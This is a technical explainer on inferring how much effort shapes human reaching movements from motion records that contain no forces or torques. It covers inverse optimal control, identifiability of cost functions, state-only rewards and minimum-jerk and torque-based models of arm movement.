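# Inferring effort, energy and control costs from demonstrations without actions

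## What a record of movement leaves out

Inferring effort from demonstrations means estimating how much the effort of moving influenced a person's choice of movement, using only a record of where the body went. Such a record, which may be a video or a motion-capture file, is called an action-free demonstration because it contains the demonstrator's positions, postures and velocities over time but not the muscle forces and joint torques (turning forces) that produced them. Motor neuroscientists, biomechanists and roboticists all work on this problem but use different vocabularies.

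In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011), twenty seated people reached out to touch a vertical bar with a fingertip while ten cameras tracked six reflective markers on the arm and head, 100 times a second. A reach lasted about 0.7 seconds, so its record has about 70 rows of 18 numbers (three coordinates per marker), or roughly 1,260 numbers. This record doesn't include forces, the mass of the arm, or any sign of how hard the biceps pulled or how tiring the person found the reach.

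### States, actions and costs

The state of a body is its configuration and motion at one moment, and the action is the control applied to the body. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) models the arm as two rigid links in a vertical plane. The state consists of the shoulder and elbow angles and their angular velocities, and the action consists of the torques at the two joints. The present state and action determine the next state through the laws of mechanics. The trajectory is the sequence of states over the whole reach.

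Which quantities count as state and which as action is partly the modeller's choice. Berret and colleagues treat the motor neurons' command to the muscles as the action, and in their model this command sets the second derivative of torque. Torque then becomes part of the state, which describes the body's present condition, but cameras cannot record it.

A cost is a number attached to a movement, lower for movements that the person prefers. A reward is the same thing with the sign reversed. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (2021) uses a typical cost for reaching:

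(x_p(T) − x*)² + (v · x_v(T))² + (f · x_f(T))² + r/(M − 1) · Σ u²

Here x_p, x_v and x_f are the position, velocity and force at the final time T, x* is the target, and u is the control at each of M time steps. The first term is the squared miss. The next two penalise a hand that arrives still moving or still pushing. The last is an effort term, meaning any part of the cost that depends on the action, and its weight r sets how much effort counts relative to the other terms. The squared miss needs no weight because only the ratios between weights affect which movement is best. An observer can compute the miss from the motion-capture file and the position of the cup, but has to reconstruct u before computing Σ u².

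Inverse optimal control is the search for a cost function under which an observed movement would be optimal. Usually, the researcher chooses candidate costs Φ₁, Φ₂, …, assumes that the person minimised a weighted sum w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …, and adjusts the weights until the model's best movement resembles the recorded one. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually allow for imperfect behaviour. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a trajectory proportional to e raised to minus its total cost, so a wasteful reach is unlikely but possible. The two names overlap, since the 2021 work above also fits noisy behaviour by maximum likelihood, under the name inverse optimal control.

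With the effort term, a researcher who knows how much a person minds torque can predict how that person would reach while wearing a heavy bracelet or sitting in a lower chair, where copying the old trajectory would not help. The term also helps researchers interpret preferences correctly, because someone who takes the nearer of two cups may like it better or may only be avoiding a longer reach. A robot's planner needs the term too, whether to move the robot with little effort or to infer early in a person's reach what the person wants, so that the robot can yield or help.

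### From motion to torque

The first hidden quantity behind the motion is the net joint torque, the total turning force at a joint after the pulls of opposing muscles have partly cancelled. For an arm that touches nothing, the equation of motion gives it as

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q)

where q is the list of joint angles, one dot marks a rate of change (angular velocity) and two dots mark angular acceleration.

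M(q) is the inertia matrix, which converts accelerations into torques. It depends on posture, so swinging a straight arm from the shoulder takes more torque than swinging a folded one. It also links the joints, so bending the elbow quickly requires torque at the shoulder to keep the upper arm still. The second term collects the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, the forces that one moving segment exerts on another, and is zero when the arm is at rest. Both terms quadruple if a person traces the same path in half the time. G(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. It depends only on posture, so it is present even when the arm is still. Berret and colleagues add a fourth term for viscosity, the resistance of the joint's tissues to motion.

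Computing τ from the motion is called inverse dynamics. The motion determines every term on one side of the equation, so the forces on the other side are the only unknowns (OpenSim, *How Inverse Dynamics Works*). Many biomechanists use OpenSim, a free software package, for this and related calculations (Seth, Hicks and colleagues, *OpenSim*, 2018).

Calculating joint torques from movement requires the mass and inertia of each body segment. Marker positions give the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, but not their masses. Mehrdad and colleagues take the inertial values from anthropometric tables, which estimate a segment's mass from measurements of other people. The calculation also requires any outside forces on the body. To compute joint torques for walking in *Metabolic cost calculations of gait using musculoskeletal energy models, a comparison study*, Koelewijn, Heinrich and van den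 Bogert (2019) needed a treadmill with force plates as well as markers. When someone reaches for a cup, there are no such contact forces until the hand closes on it. If the cup holds 300 grams of water, 35 centimetres from the elbow with the forearm level, the water adds about one newton-metre of torque at the elbow. But if the person lifts a full cup and an empty one along the same path at the same speed, the two movement recordings are identical.

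### From torque to felt effort

The next quantity is the force in each muscle, which knowledge of the body is no longer enough to determine. Each muscle contributes a torque equal to its force times its moment arm (its leverage at the joint), and a body has many more muscles than joint angles. The model in *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* has 23 joint angles and 92 muscles. Measured moment arms and muscle strengths narrow the possibilities, but countless combinations of muscle forces still produce the same torques, including combinations with co-contraction, in which opposing muscles pull at once.

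Analysts choose among the possible muscle forces by making an assumption. OpenSim's *Getting Started with Static Optimization* describes the standard one, which is that at each instant the muscles produce the torques with the smallest possible sum of squared activations. Activation is how strongly a muscle is switched on, from 0 to 1. The fatigue model minimises a sum of cubes instead, on the grounds that this spreads the load in a way closer to measured muscle use. Either rule may be reasonable for estimating the load on a tendon, but both are awkward for inferring effort because they assume that people economise on it. If a researcher computes muscle forces this way and then finds that the person's muscles were working economically, the finding comes partly from the assumption.

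Metabolic energy, the chemical energy that the body spends, comes next. Muscles turn part of it into mechanical work and lose the rest as heat, and the heat leaves no trace in the motion. Four of the seven energy models that Koelewijn and colleagues compare write the energy rate of a muscle as

Ė = ẇ + ḣ_a + ḣ_m + ḣ_sl

which is the rate of work plus the heat rates for activating the muscle, for maintaining its contraction, and for its shortening or lengthening. To use the formula an analyst needs the activation, length and velocity of every muscle, and therefore all the assumptions of the previous step, plus a decision about which model to believe. That decision is not a small one. For level walking, the average estimates ran from 1.1 to 4.3 joules per kilogram per metre, depending on the model. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, argue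 that the usual accounts also underrate a further expense, proportional to how fast a muscle's force changes, because the muscle must pump calcium each time it switches on and off.

The alternative is to measure energy from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. This avoids the muscle model, but it needs minutes of steady activity. Koelewijn and colleagues, for example, had people walk for seven minutes at a time and discarded the first three. The method is therefore too slow to measure a single reach for a cup, which takes less than a second.

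Felt effort is a person's own sense of how hard a movement is, and it may be what enters their decisions. Cos (2017), in *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, points out that nobody can assess it directly, whereas metabolic energy can be physically measured. Experimenters must instead ask people for ratings or watch them choose between movements. Felt effort may not follow from energy at all. *Dietary interventions interact with the perception of effort and enhance endurance performance* reviews one account in which the feeling comes from the brain's processing of a copy of its own motor command, and signals from the muscles affect it only indirectly.

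Evidence is mixed on how closely the metabolic energy a movement uses matches how much people mind the effort. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, Summerside and Ahmed (2021) found that people choosing between reaches valued effort roughly in line with the energy used on average, but individuals varied widely. In *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017) found choices that metabolic energy could not easily explain. The studies used different movements and methods, so their results need not conflict, but together they show that metabolic energy is not a reliable measure of how much a particular person minds a movement.

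### The candidate costs

Since nobody knows in advance which of these quantities a person tries to keep low, researchers have proposed a cost for nearly every one. The table gives the usual formulas. An integral adds up the quantity over the movement, and a product such as τᵀτ is the sum of the squared torques over the joints.

| Cost | Formula | Needed besides the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | ∫ τᵀτ dt | Body masses, outside forces |
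| Absolute work | ∫ ∣q̇ᵀτ∣ dt | Body masses, outside forces |
| Squared torque change | ∫ τ̇ᵀτ̇ dt | Body masses, outside forces |
| Squared muscle activation | ∫ Σ aᵢ² dt | The above, plus muscle geometry and strength, and a rule for sharing torque among muscles |
| Metabolic energy | ∫ Σ Ėᵢ dt | The above, plus an energy model; or breath measurements |
| Squared joint acceleration | ∫ q̈ᵀq̈ dt | Nothing |
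| Squared jerk | ∫ ‖d³x/dt³‖² dt | Nothing |

The effort terms in the first five rows can disagree sharply about the same behaviour. Suppose the person holds the cup still at arm's length. Squared torque accumulates every second because the arm has to support the cup and its own weight against gravity. Absolute work, which depends on torque times angular velocity, is zero because the joints don't move. Squared torque change is also zero because the torque is constant. The muscles are still active and burning energy. A person minimizing squared torque would therefore have a reason to put the cup down that a person minimizing only mechanical work would not.

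Small differences in notation matter too. The formula for absolute work above, which Mehrdad and colleagues use, takes the absolute value after summing over the joints. Positive power at the shoulder can then offset negative power at the elbow, as if energy could pass between the joints without loss. An analyst who takes the absolute value joint by joint gets a larger figure for the same reach. Work is also measured in joules and squared torque is not, so a weight of 2 on one and 1 on the other doesn't show which counted for more. Berret and colleagues rescaled each candidate by its typical size before fitting the weights.

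The last two rows are purely kinematic. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, here calculated from the hand position x, and the minimum-jerk model of reaching assumes that people minimize it. A kinematic quantity used in place of an effort term is a kinematic proxy. Researchers do not always distinguish such proxies from effort terms. *An Optimization-Based Model for Full-body Reaching Movements* (2011) writes the cost of a reach as the task error plus λ∫uᵀRu dt, where λ is a weight and R sets the importance of each joint. It calls the second part the "physiological cost" and lets u be joint torque, torque change, joint power or hand jerk. Of these, only jerk has the same value for the full cup and the empty one when the hand moves identically.

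## Theory: what states alone determine about the cost of actions

The smallest model that contains both motion and effort has one state and one action. Let x be the distance from a hand to its target, and let the hand move in steps according to

x′ = ax + bu

where x′ is the next state, u is the action, a is the share of the distance that would remain if the person did nothing, and b is the actuator strength, meaning how far one unit of action moves the hand. With a = 1 the hand stays put until the person acts. Each step costs qx² + ru², so q is the price of being away from the target and r is the effort weight. The person minimises the sum over all steps.

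Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem, because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The best policy is always a rule of the form u = −kx, with a constant k called the gain. To find k, write Px² for the lowest possible total cost starting from x. Then

P = q + a²P − (abP)²/(r + b²P) and k = abP/(r + b²P)

If a, b, q and r all equal 1, the equation for P reduces to P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and k = 0.618. Each step covers 61.8% of the remaining distance and leaves 38.2%. A hand that starts 10 centimetres from a cup is 3.82 centimetres away after one step, 1.46 after two and 0.56 after three.

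Now let b = 2 and r = 4, so the actuator is twice as strong and the person minds each unit of squared action four times as much. P is still 1.618, but the gain halves to 0.309. Each unit of action now moves the hand twice as far, so a step again covers 2 × 0.309 = 0.618 of the distance, and the two records are identical.

The general rule follows by eliminating P. Let c be the share of the distance that remains after each step, which an observer can read directly from the record. Then

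qb²/r = (a − c)(1 − ac)/c

The right-hand side contains only a and c, so an observer who knows a can learn only the combination qb²/r, not q, b or r individually. More data of the same kind will not help, because the formula already assumes a perfect record.

For one person in one setting, this ambiguity is little more than a choice of units. If a weight on the wrist halves b, both descriptions above predict the same slower reach. The ambiguity matters when comparing different people, or the same person at different times. Suppose a patient's reaches slow down after an illness, so that half the distance remains after each step instead of 38.2%. The ratio qb²/r has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Three explanations fit the reaches equally well: the muscles may have lost about 29% of their strength, the patient may mind effort twice as much as before, or the patient may care half as much about getting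 to the target.

If r = 0, the gain is a/b and the hand arrives in a single step, whatever the value of q. In this model, gradual arrival therefore indicates a positive effort weight. With a = 1, the model cannot explain a hand that overshoots the target and comes back from the other side, because c is then negative and the formula would need a negative effort weight to match it.

### Effort rewritten as a cost on motion

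An observer who knows a and b can solve for the action, u = (x′ − ax)/b, and put the result back into the effort term:

ru² = (r/b²)(x′ − ax)²

The right-hand side contains only states. The same substitution works for any action cost, squared or not. If g(x, x′) is the action that takes the body from x to x′, a cost C(x, u) becomes C(x, g(x, x′)), which depends only on successive states. The substitution requires that the observer knows the dynamics, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that no two actions lead from the same state to the same next state. Under these conditions, the observer can work out the actions from the states, so seeing the actions would add no information. Inverse dynamics is this substitution for an arm, with joint torque as the action.

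The observer does lose the distinction between effort and a preference for certain motions. With a = b = 1, u² equals (x′ − x)², the squared length of the step, so a person who dislikes effort moves exactly like one who doesn't mind effort but dislikes moving fast.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from adding w(x′² − x²) to the cost of every step, where w is any number. Over a whole reach, the additions cancel except for −w times the squared starting distance, which the person cannot change, so the best reach stays the same. With w = −0.5, for example, the cost x² + u² becomes x² − xu + 0.5u², which has half the weight on squared effort and a new cross term (a product of state and action). Machine-learning researchers call this kind of addition potential shaping. The formula for qb²/r above avoids the ambiguity only because it assumes that the cost has no cross term.

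These costs differ once the dynamics change. The table gives the share of the distance remaining after each step, first at the original actuator strength and then at half that strength, as if the person wore a heavy bracelet.

| Cost per step | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + u² (minds effort) | 0.382 | 0.610 |
| x² + (x′ − x)² (dislikes speed) | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| x² − xu + 0.5u² (with cross term) | 0.382 | 0.566 |
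| x² (minds only distance) | 0 | 0 |

An observer who has seen only the unloaded arm can reject the last row but cannot choose among the others. One record of the loaded arm would be enough to choose among them, if the observer knows how much the load changed b.

Each of the three conditions can fail. The inferred effort weight r scales with the square of the strength b that the observer assumes, so overestimating b by 10% inflates r by 21%.

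If random disturbances also push the hand, (x′ − ax)/b gives the action plus the disturbance, and squaring it to estimate effort makes even an idle person appear to exert some. Averaging many transitions from the same state recovers the average action but not the spread of the actions, because the scatter may come from the disturbances or from the person's own variable choices. This is one reason estimates of effort weights go wrong on noisy data.

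The substitution also fails when a body has more actuators than motions. Suppose two motors drive the same hand, so that x′ = x + u₁ + u₂, with effort cost r₁u₁² + r₂u₂². The optimal way to produce a given step is to split it between the motors in inverse proportion to their weights, and the pair then behaves like a single motor with weight r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). This combined weight is 1 for motor weights of 2 and 2, and also for 1.5 and 3. The record contains only the sum of the two actions, so an observer cannot distinguish these pairs of weights. The same problem arises with the muscles around a joint.

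### Uniqueness when the person acts optimally

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes an optimal policy can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. He treated a system with one input and no time limit, as in the example above. *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2024) traces the later extensions to several inputs and to movements of finite duration. *Inverse Optimal Control Problem* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2018) starts from the common assumption in physiology that people move optimally, and examines whether the cost behind a movement is unique.

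Jean and Maslovskaya's 2024 work is close to the problem of action-free demonstrations because its data are optimal state trajectories without controls. The observer knows the dynamics ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x and u may now be vectors and A and B are matrices that may vary over time. The observer also has the optimal trajectory between every pair of start and end points, for every duration. Jean and Maslovskaya prove that two matrices summarise all these trajectories. Each trajectory is the sum of a part that dies away after the start and a part that builds up towards the end, and each matrix governs one of the parts.

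Different costs can produce the same collection, even when they differ by more than a constant factor. To remove the ambiguity that comes from shaping, the analysis replaces each cost by a standard representative, or canonical cost. According to *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018), Nori and Frezza showed in 2004 that every quadratic cost has such a form, with a cross term, that generates the same control. In the scalar example, choosing w = P = 1.618 turns x² + u² into

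2.618(u + 0.618x)²

which is zero whenever the person follows the optimal rule. The canonical cost makes plain how little one scalar record contains, since only the 0.618 affects behaviour.

States determine more about the cost when there are several inputs. In continuous time the canonical cost is (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), where R is the person's original matrix of effort weights, because shaping alters the state and cross terms but not the squared-action term. Jean and Maslovskaya find that the trajectories determine this cost, up to a common factor, unless the problem has a product structure, meaning that it splits into parts that don't interact. They show that the cost is typically unique in this sense when the system and cost stay constant over time. So perfect state data on a known arm would normally be enough to recover how the person weights shoulder torque relative to elbow torque. They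 would not be enough if the two joints moved independently, because each joint would then have its own best movement, and doubling the weight on one joint's cost would change neither movement.

This theorem supports inferring effort from states, but it assumes noiseless recordings of reaches between every pair of points at every duration, which no laboratory has. It also requires that B be injective, meaning that different actions always have different effects, which rules out the two-motor hand.

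Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the recovery of R more directly. They assume that the observer knows the costs on states and the feedback matrix K(t), which gives the person's action in every state at every moment. R is then unique if and only if the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the movement, which can happen only if B has full column rank (the same condition as injectivity). In the two-motor hand, for example, R contains three unknown numbers if it may include a term for the product u₁u₂, but the optimality condition RK = −BᵀP supplies only two equations. Even seeing both actions therefore doesn't determine R unless the observer assumes that the product term is zero.

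Their result takes the feedback law as given, so it isn't a theorem about state-only records. But when A and B are known and B has full column rank, an observer can also recover K(t) from sufficiently varied trajectories, because ẋ − Ax can be computed from the states and equals BKx. The condition that makes R recoverable also lets the observer reconstruct the missing actions.

### When behaviour needs no effort term

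People do not repeat a movement exactly, and a second group of theorems allows for this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In state s it chooses action a with probability π(a|s), and then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). It maximises its rewards plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, so the agent favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

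Suppose that an observer knows T, γ, λ and every choice probability. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′) + v(s)

where the sum runs over next states and v can be any function of the state. The function v stands for how well off the agent expects to be from each state onwards, and behaviour in one environment gives no information about it. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply 40 independent numbers, because the five in each state must sum to one, and the other 10 numbers remain free.

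Cao, Cohen and Szpruch tested this case numerically. From six random starting points, their fitting procedure reproduced the agent's policy almost perfectly but got the rewards wrong. They then added the policy of a second agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, and recovered the rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error.

The uncertainty about v matters for effort because an observer may be able to choose v so that all dependence on the action disappears. A reward that depends on states alone would then explain the behaviour, and nothing in the data would call for an effort term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give the exact condition. There has to be a single function v such that, for every state s and every pair of actions a and a₀,

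λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [T(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, a₀)]v(s′)

The left-hand side is how strongly the agent prefers one action to the other, and the right-hand side is how much better its consequences are. A state-only reward exists when the resulting states completely account for the agent's preferences between actions.

If transitions are deterministic and each action leads to a different place, an observer can check the condition without seeing actions. The odds of going to B rather than C must then be the same from every state that is one move from both. Someone who goes to B nine times out of ten when B is nearer, and to C nine times out of ten when C is nearer, violates the condition. No reward on states alone can explain that person's choices, and the effort of the longer move is an obvious possible explanation. If an easy and a hard action lead to the same place, a preference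 for the easy one also violates the condition, but an observer who sees only states can't detect it.

For a one-variable linear-quadratic problem with noise, the condition becomes a formula for the gain k. When the noise does not depend on the action, a state-only reward exists only if k = a/b, which means the hand arrives in one step on average. In the shaping example, no value of w makes x² + u² + w(2xu + u²) depend on the state alone, because removing the squared action requires w = −1 and removing the cross term requires w = 0.

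The answer changes if larger actions bring more noise, as they do in human muscle. Suppose that the standard deviation of the noise is σ times the size of the action, and a = b = 1. A state-only reward then exists when

k = 1/(1 + σ²)

An agent with σ² = 0.618 would cover 61.8% of the remaining distance at each step, on average, even if it didn't mind effort at all, because a bigger push might miss. So gradual arrival by itself doesn't prove that a person dislikes effort. With less noise, at σ = 0.1, the formula gives a gain of 0.99, so in this simple model effort would have to explain nearly all of a gradual approach.

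When a state-only reward exists, it may be unique. For deterministic transitions, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that the data determine it up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one move from some common state, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. Uniqueness here means only that one state-only reward fits. If the true reward includes effort and the behaviour violates the existence condition above, no state-only reward is right. For that case, Cao et al. suggest choosing the v that comes nearest to satisfying the existence condition, which makes the action-dependent part of the reward as small as possible. This is a sensible default, but it biases estimates of how much effort matters downwards.

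### Assuming the control cost instead of inferring it

In *Inverse optimal control with linearly-solvable MDPs* (2010), Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov get state costs out of transitions alone by fixing the form of the control cost in advance. Their starting point is the passive dynamics p(s′|s), the probabilities of the next state if the agent exerts no control. The agent does not choose among named actions. It chooses the next-state probabilities themselves, π(s′|s), and pays

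ℓ(s) + Σ π(s′|s) log[π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)]

at each step. Here ℓ(s) is the cost of being in state s. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the agent lets things take their course.

With this cost, the optimal probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s) times e raised to −v(s′), where v is now the expected future cost. An observer who knows the passive dynamics can compare them with the observed transitions and find v up to a constant. The state cost follows from

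ℓ(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′|s)e^(−v(s′))

Suppose an uncontrolled hand would stay where it is half the time and drift one place towards the cup half the time, but the observed hand moves towards the cup 80% of the time. The odds of moving towards the cup have risen from 1 to 4, so the future cost must be lower by log 4, or about 1.39, in the place nearer the cup. The control cost of this change is 0.19 per step.

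The method needs no record of actions because the assumption already determines their cost. When the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and enters the system in the same way as the action, the divergence equals u²/2σ², a squared-effort term whose weight depends only on the noise and is not estimated from the data. If two people have equally noisy muscles and one minds effort twice as much, the estimated state costs for that person will be half as large. The method can therefore be a good way to learn goals, but it can't compare people's aversion to effort.

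Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has a similar-looking term, which rewards the entropy of the agent's choices. For a finite set of actions, this entropy equals a constant minus the divergence between the distribution of choices and a uniform distribution, so rewarding it is the same as penalizing the agent for departing from completely random behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that this penalty makes the total reward depend on actions even when the stated reward does not.

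The entropy term is a poor substitute for an effort term, though, because its baseline is random action, whereas Dvijotham and Todorov's baseline is inaction. If the actions are torques between −10 and 10 newton-metres, the entropy term penalizes always choosing 10 exactly as much as always choosing 0. In the scalar model, if the agent has a reward of −x² with an entropy term and no effort term, its average action still takes it to the target in one step. Entropy scatters the landing points around the target but doesn't slow the approach. A fitted model can account for gradual arrival only if it contains an effort term or something else with the same effect, such as noise that grows with the action.

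The choice of entropy also affects what an observer can identify. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that recovery of the reward up to shaping depends on the entropy term, and can fail if the agent's randomness takes another form or if the agent has to respect constraints. Under some alternatives to ordinary entropy, the agent never chooses certain actions, so the observer learns only that those actions were bad enough to avoid, not how bad they were. Human movement has many constraints, such as joint limits, so the guarantee of recovery is weaker for people than for the idealised agent.

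### The case for and against state-only rewards

When the record contains only states, one option is to let the reward depend only on states too. *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) makes the best-known argument for doing so. A reward that may depend on actions can absorb a shaping term that contains the dynamics of the environment where the demonstrator was observed. This term does not affect the optimal behaviour in that environment, but it does in a new one with different dynamics. A state-only reward cannot absorb such a term. For example, the cost with the cross term in the table above predicts the unloaded reach perfectly, but for the loaded reach it predicts that 0.566 of the distance remains after each step, when the true figure is 0.610.

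In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) similarly recommend state-only rewards for transfer to new dynamics, and rewards on states and actions for efficient imitation of the expert. Theory gives this some support. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is only certain to carry over to new dynamics if the observer has identified it up to a constant, and restricting the reward to states is one way to do this.

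This all assumes that the demonstrator's reward depends only on states. That may be nearly true of a simulated robot whose designer included little or no torque penalty. It is false for a person wearing a heavy bracelet, and restricting the reward to states then discards the part that should respond to the change in load. The state-only cost in the last row of the table predicts a one-step reach with or without the load. It transfers without distortion but is much less accurate than the cost with the cross term.

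Leaving out effort also distorts what the observer infers about goals. Suppose that target A is worth 5 to a person and is 1 unit away, while target B is worth 7 and is 3 units away in the other direction. Effort costs 2 per unit of distance. A then yields 5 − 2 = 3 and B yields 7 − 6 = 1, so the person picks A. An observer who omits effort wrongly concludes that the person values A more. A robot relying on this conclusion would fetch A, although the person would have preferred B.

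The observer can't discover the mistake by watching more carefully how the hand approaches A. An effort cost proportional to distance is the same for every direct path, fast or slow, so it affects which target the person chooses but not how the hand moves there. Repeated choices from the same spot don't help either. If the person is somewhat inconsistent and chooses each target with probability proportional to e raised to its net value, they choose A 88% of the time. The observer would infer from this that A is worth 2 more than B, when B is actually worth 2 more than A. The error of 4 equals the effort cost per unit of distance times the extra distance to B.

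Adding choices from a second starting point separates value from effort without any record of forces. When the person starts midway between the targets, both are 2 units away and the effort cancels. The person now picks B 88% of the time, which shows that B is worth 2 more. Moving the starting point by 1 unit changed the difference in distance by 2 and the difference in net value by 4, so each extra unit of distance lowers a target's net value by 2.

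In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) develop this idea for rewards on states in general. They distinguish ambiguities that no experiment can remove, such as the units of reward, from those that remain only because the observer has watched the agent in a single environment. An observer who can choose the environments freely can remove the second kind with a small number of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a compatible result for rewards that depend on actions, and find that two environments usually suffice if they differ in the right way.

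Changing the starting point is not always enough to identify an effort cost, because the person may be impatient and not mind effort at all. If each unit of distance takes one step, a state-only reward of −2 for every step before arrival predicts the same choices as the effort cost from both starting points. The two explanations predict different choices when the person can rest on the way, since resting takes time but no effort, or when an experimenter makes the movement harder without making it longer.

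## Smoothness measures used in place of effort

When people reach for something on a table, the hand usually follows a nearly straight path, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. Researchers have often explained this pattern with a cost function that penalizes jerky movement. Such a function can replace an effort term only where the smoothest movement also takes the least effort.

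### The minimum-jerk curve

In *The coordination of arm movements*, Flash and Hogan (1985) proposed that people choose the hand movement with the smallest integral of squared jerk. They tested this on people moving a hand in a horizontal plane, both directly to a target and through an intermediate point.

To find the predicted curve for a straight reach, let x(t) be the movement with the lowest cost, and add a small change εη(t) that leaves position, velocity and acceleration unchanged at both ends. To first order, the cost changes by 2ε∫x‴η‴ dt. This must be zero, because otherwise some small change would lower the cost. Integrating by parts three times gives ∫x⁽⁶⁾η dt = 0. This holds for every η only if the sixth derivative of x is zero throughout, so x is a polynomial of degree at most five.

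The end conditions supply the coefficients. Let D be the distance, T the duration and s = t/T the fraction of time elapsed. A hand that starts from zero with no velocity or acceleration has only the terms c₃s³, c₄s⁴ and c₅s⁵. Arriving at D with no velocity or acceleration requires

c₃ + c₄ + c₅ = 1, 3c₃ + 4c₄ + 5c₅ = 0 and 6c₃ + 12c₄ + 20c₅ = 0

which gives

x = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

*Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* also gives the speed as (D/T)(30s² − 60s³ + 30s⁴). The speed peaks halfway through the movement at 1.875 times its mean.

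In the formula, the start, end and duration determine the position at every moment. This makes the model easy to test, but it has no adjustable weight to represent how much a person minds effort.

### Torque change and endpoint variance

In 1989 Yoji Uno, Mitsuo Kawato and Ryoji Suzuki proposed a cost function that depends on the arm's mechanics: the squared rate of change of joint torque. Their simulated two-joint arm made five reaches in a horizontal plane, with roughly straight paths and bell-shaped speed profiles like those of people.

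Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026), in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*, reproduced the five reaches and then changed the arm's physical parameters. They measured curvature as the area between the hand's path and a straight line. Doubling the upper arm's mass changed this area by 3% on average, but doubling the forearm's mass changed it by 61%. When they replaced all the original masses and inertias with anthropometric values, the paths bent and some speed curves became lopsided.

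Real arms differ in mass and often carry things, yet people's hand paths stay roughly straight. Muramatsu and colleagues therefore doubt that the brain minimises torque change, although they compared only simulations and recorded no new movements. If a model uses the wrong forearm mass, its predicted path bends, and a procedure fitting the model to data may compensate by changing the weight on torque change. In some conditions two search methods found visibly different paths with almost the same cost, so an observed path may reveal little about which cost the person was minimising. Other researchers still penalise rapid change, but in a different quantity. *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures* (Katayama, 2025), for example, uses the rate of change of muscle stress.

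In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert removed smoothness from the cost. In their minimum-variance model, a person wants the hand to end up in the right place, but motor commands are noisy, and larger commands are noisier. Abrupt movements need large commands, so they are less accurate. Harris and Wolpert compared the model's predictions with existing recordings of eye movements, reaches and ellipse drawing. Wong and colleagues point out that the model also explains why more accurate movements have to be slower.

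The cost in this model looks very much like an effort term. Suppose that the command at time t is uₜ, that its noise has variance kuₜ², and that one unit of command at that time shifts the final position by hₜ. If the noise at different times is independent, the variance of the final position is

k Σ hₜ²uₜ²

This is a sum of squared commands, with weights that depend on the arm's mechanics and the time remaining. As in the earlier one-variable example, a person who wants only to be accurate will therefore keep their commands small.

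### One joint under several costs

In 1983, W. L. Nelson compared how minimizing different costs, such as time, force, energy and jerk, would shape a simple movement of a single mass. He related the resulting speed curves to violin bowing and to jaw movements in speech.

A joint with constant inertia I, no friction and no gravity shows how much the choice matters. Torque is I times acceleration, so minimising squared torque means minimising ∫ẍ² dt. The argument used for jerk now requires the fourth derivative to be zero. With zero velocity at both ends, the best curve is

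x = D(3s² − 2s³)

Its speed follows a parabola over time, peaking at 1.5 times the mean. The table compares it with the minimum-jerk curve and two extremes. One extreme reaches full speed instantly, holds that speed and stops instantly. The other accelerates at a constant rate for the first half of the time and brakes for the second half.

| Movement | Peak speed ÷ mean speed | Squared torque (I²D²/T³) | Absolute work (ID²/T²) | Squared jerk (D²/T⁵) |
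|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting, least work | 1 | Unbounded | 1 | Unbounded |
| Least squared torque | 1.5 | 12 | 2.25 | Unbounded |
| Minimum jerk | 1.875 | 120/7 ≈ 17.1 | 3.52 | 720 |
| Constant push and brake, least peak torque | 2 | 16 | 4 | Unbounded |

The minimum-jerk movement uses 43% more squared torque and does 56% more work than the least-torque movement. Even the constant push and brake uses less squared torque. Jerk is unbounded in three rows because the torque changes instantly, which real muscles cannot do. A model that penalizes muscle commands instead of torques would smooth these jumps even without a smoothness term.

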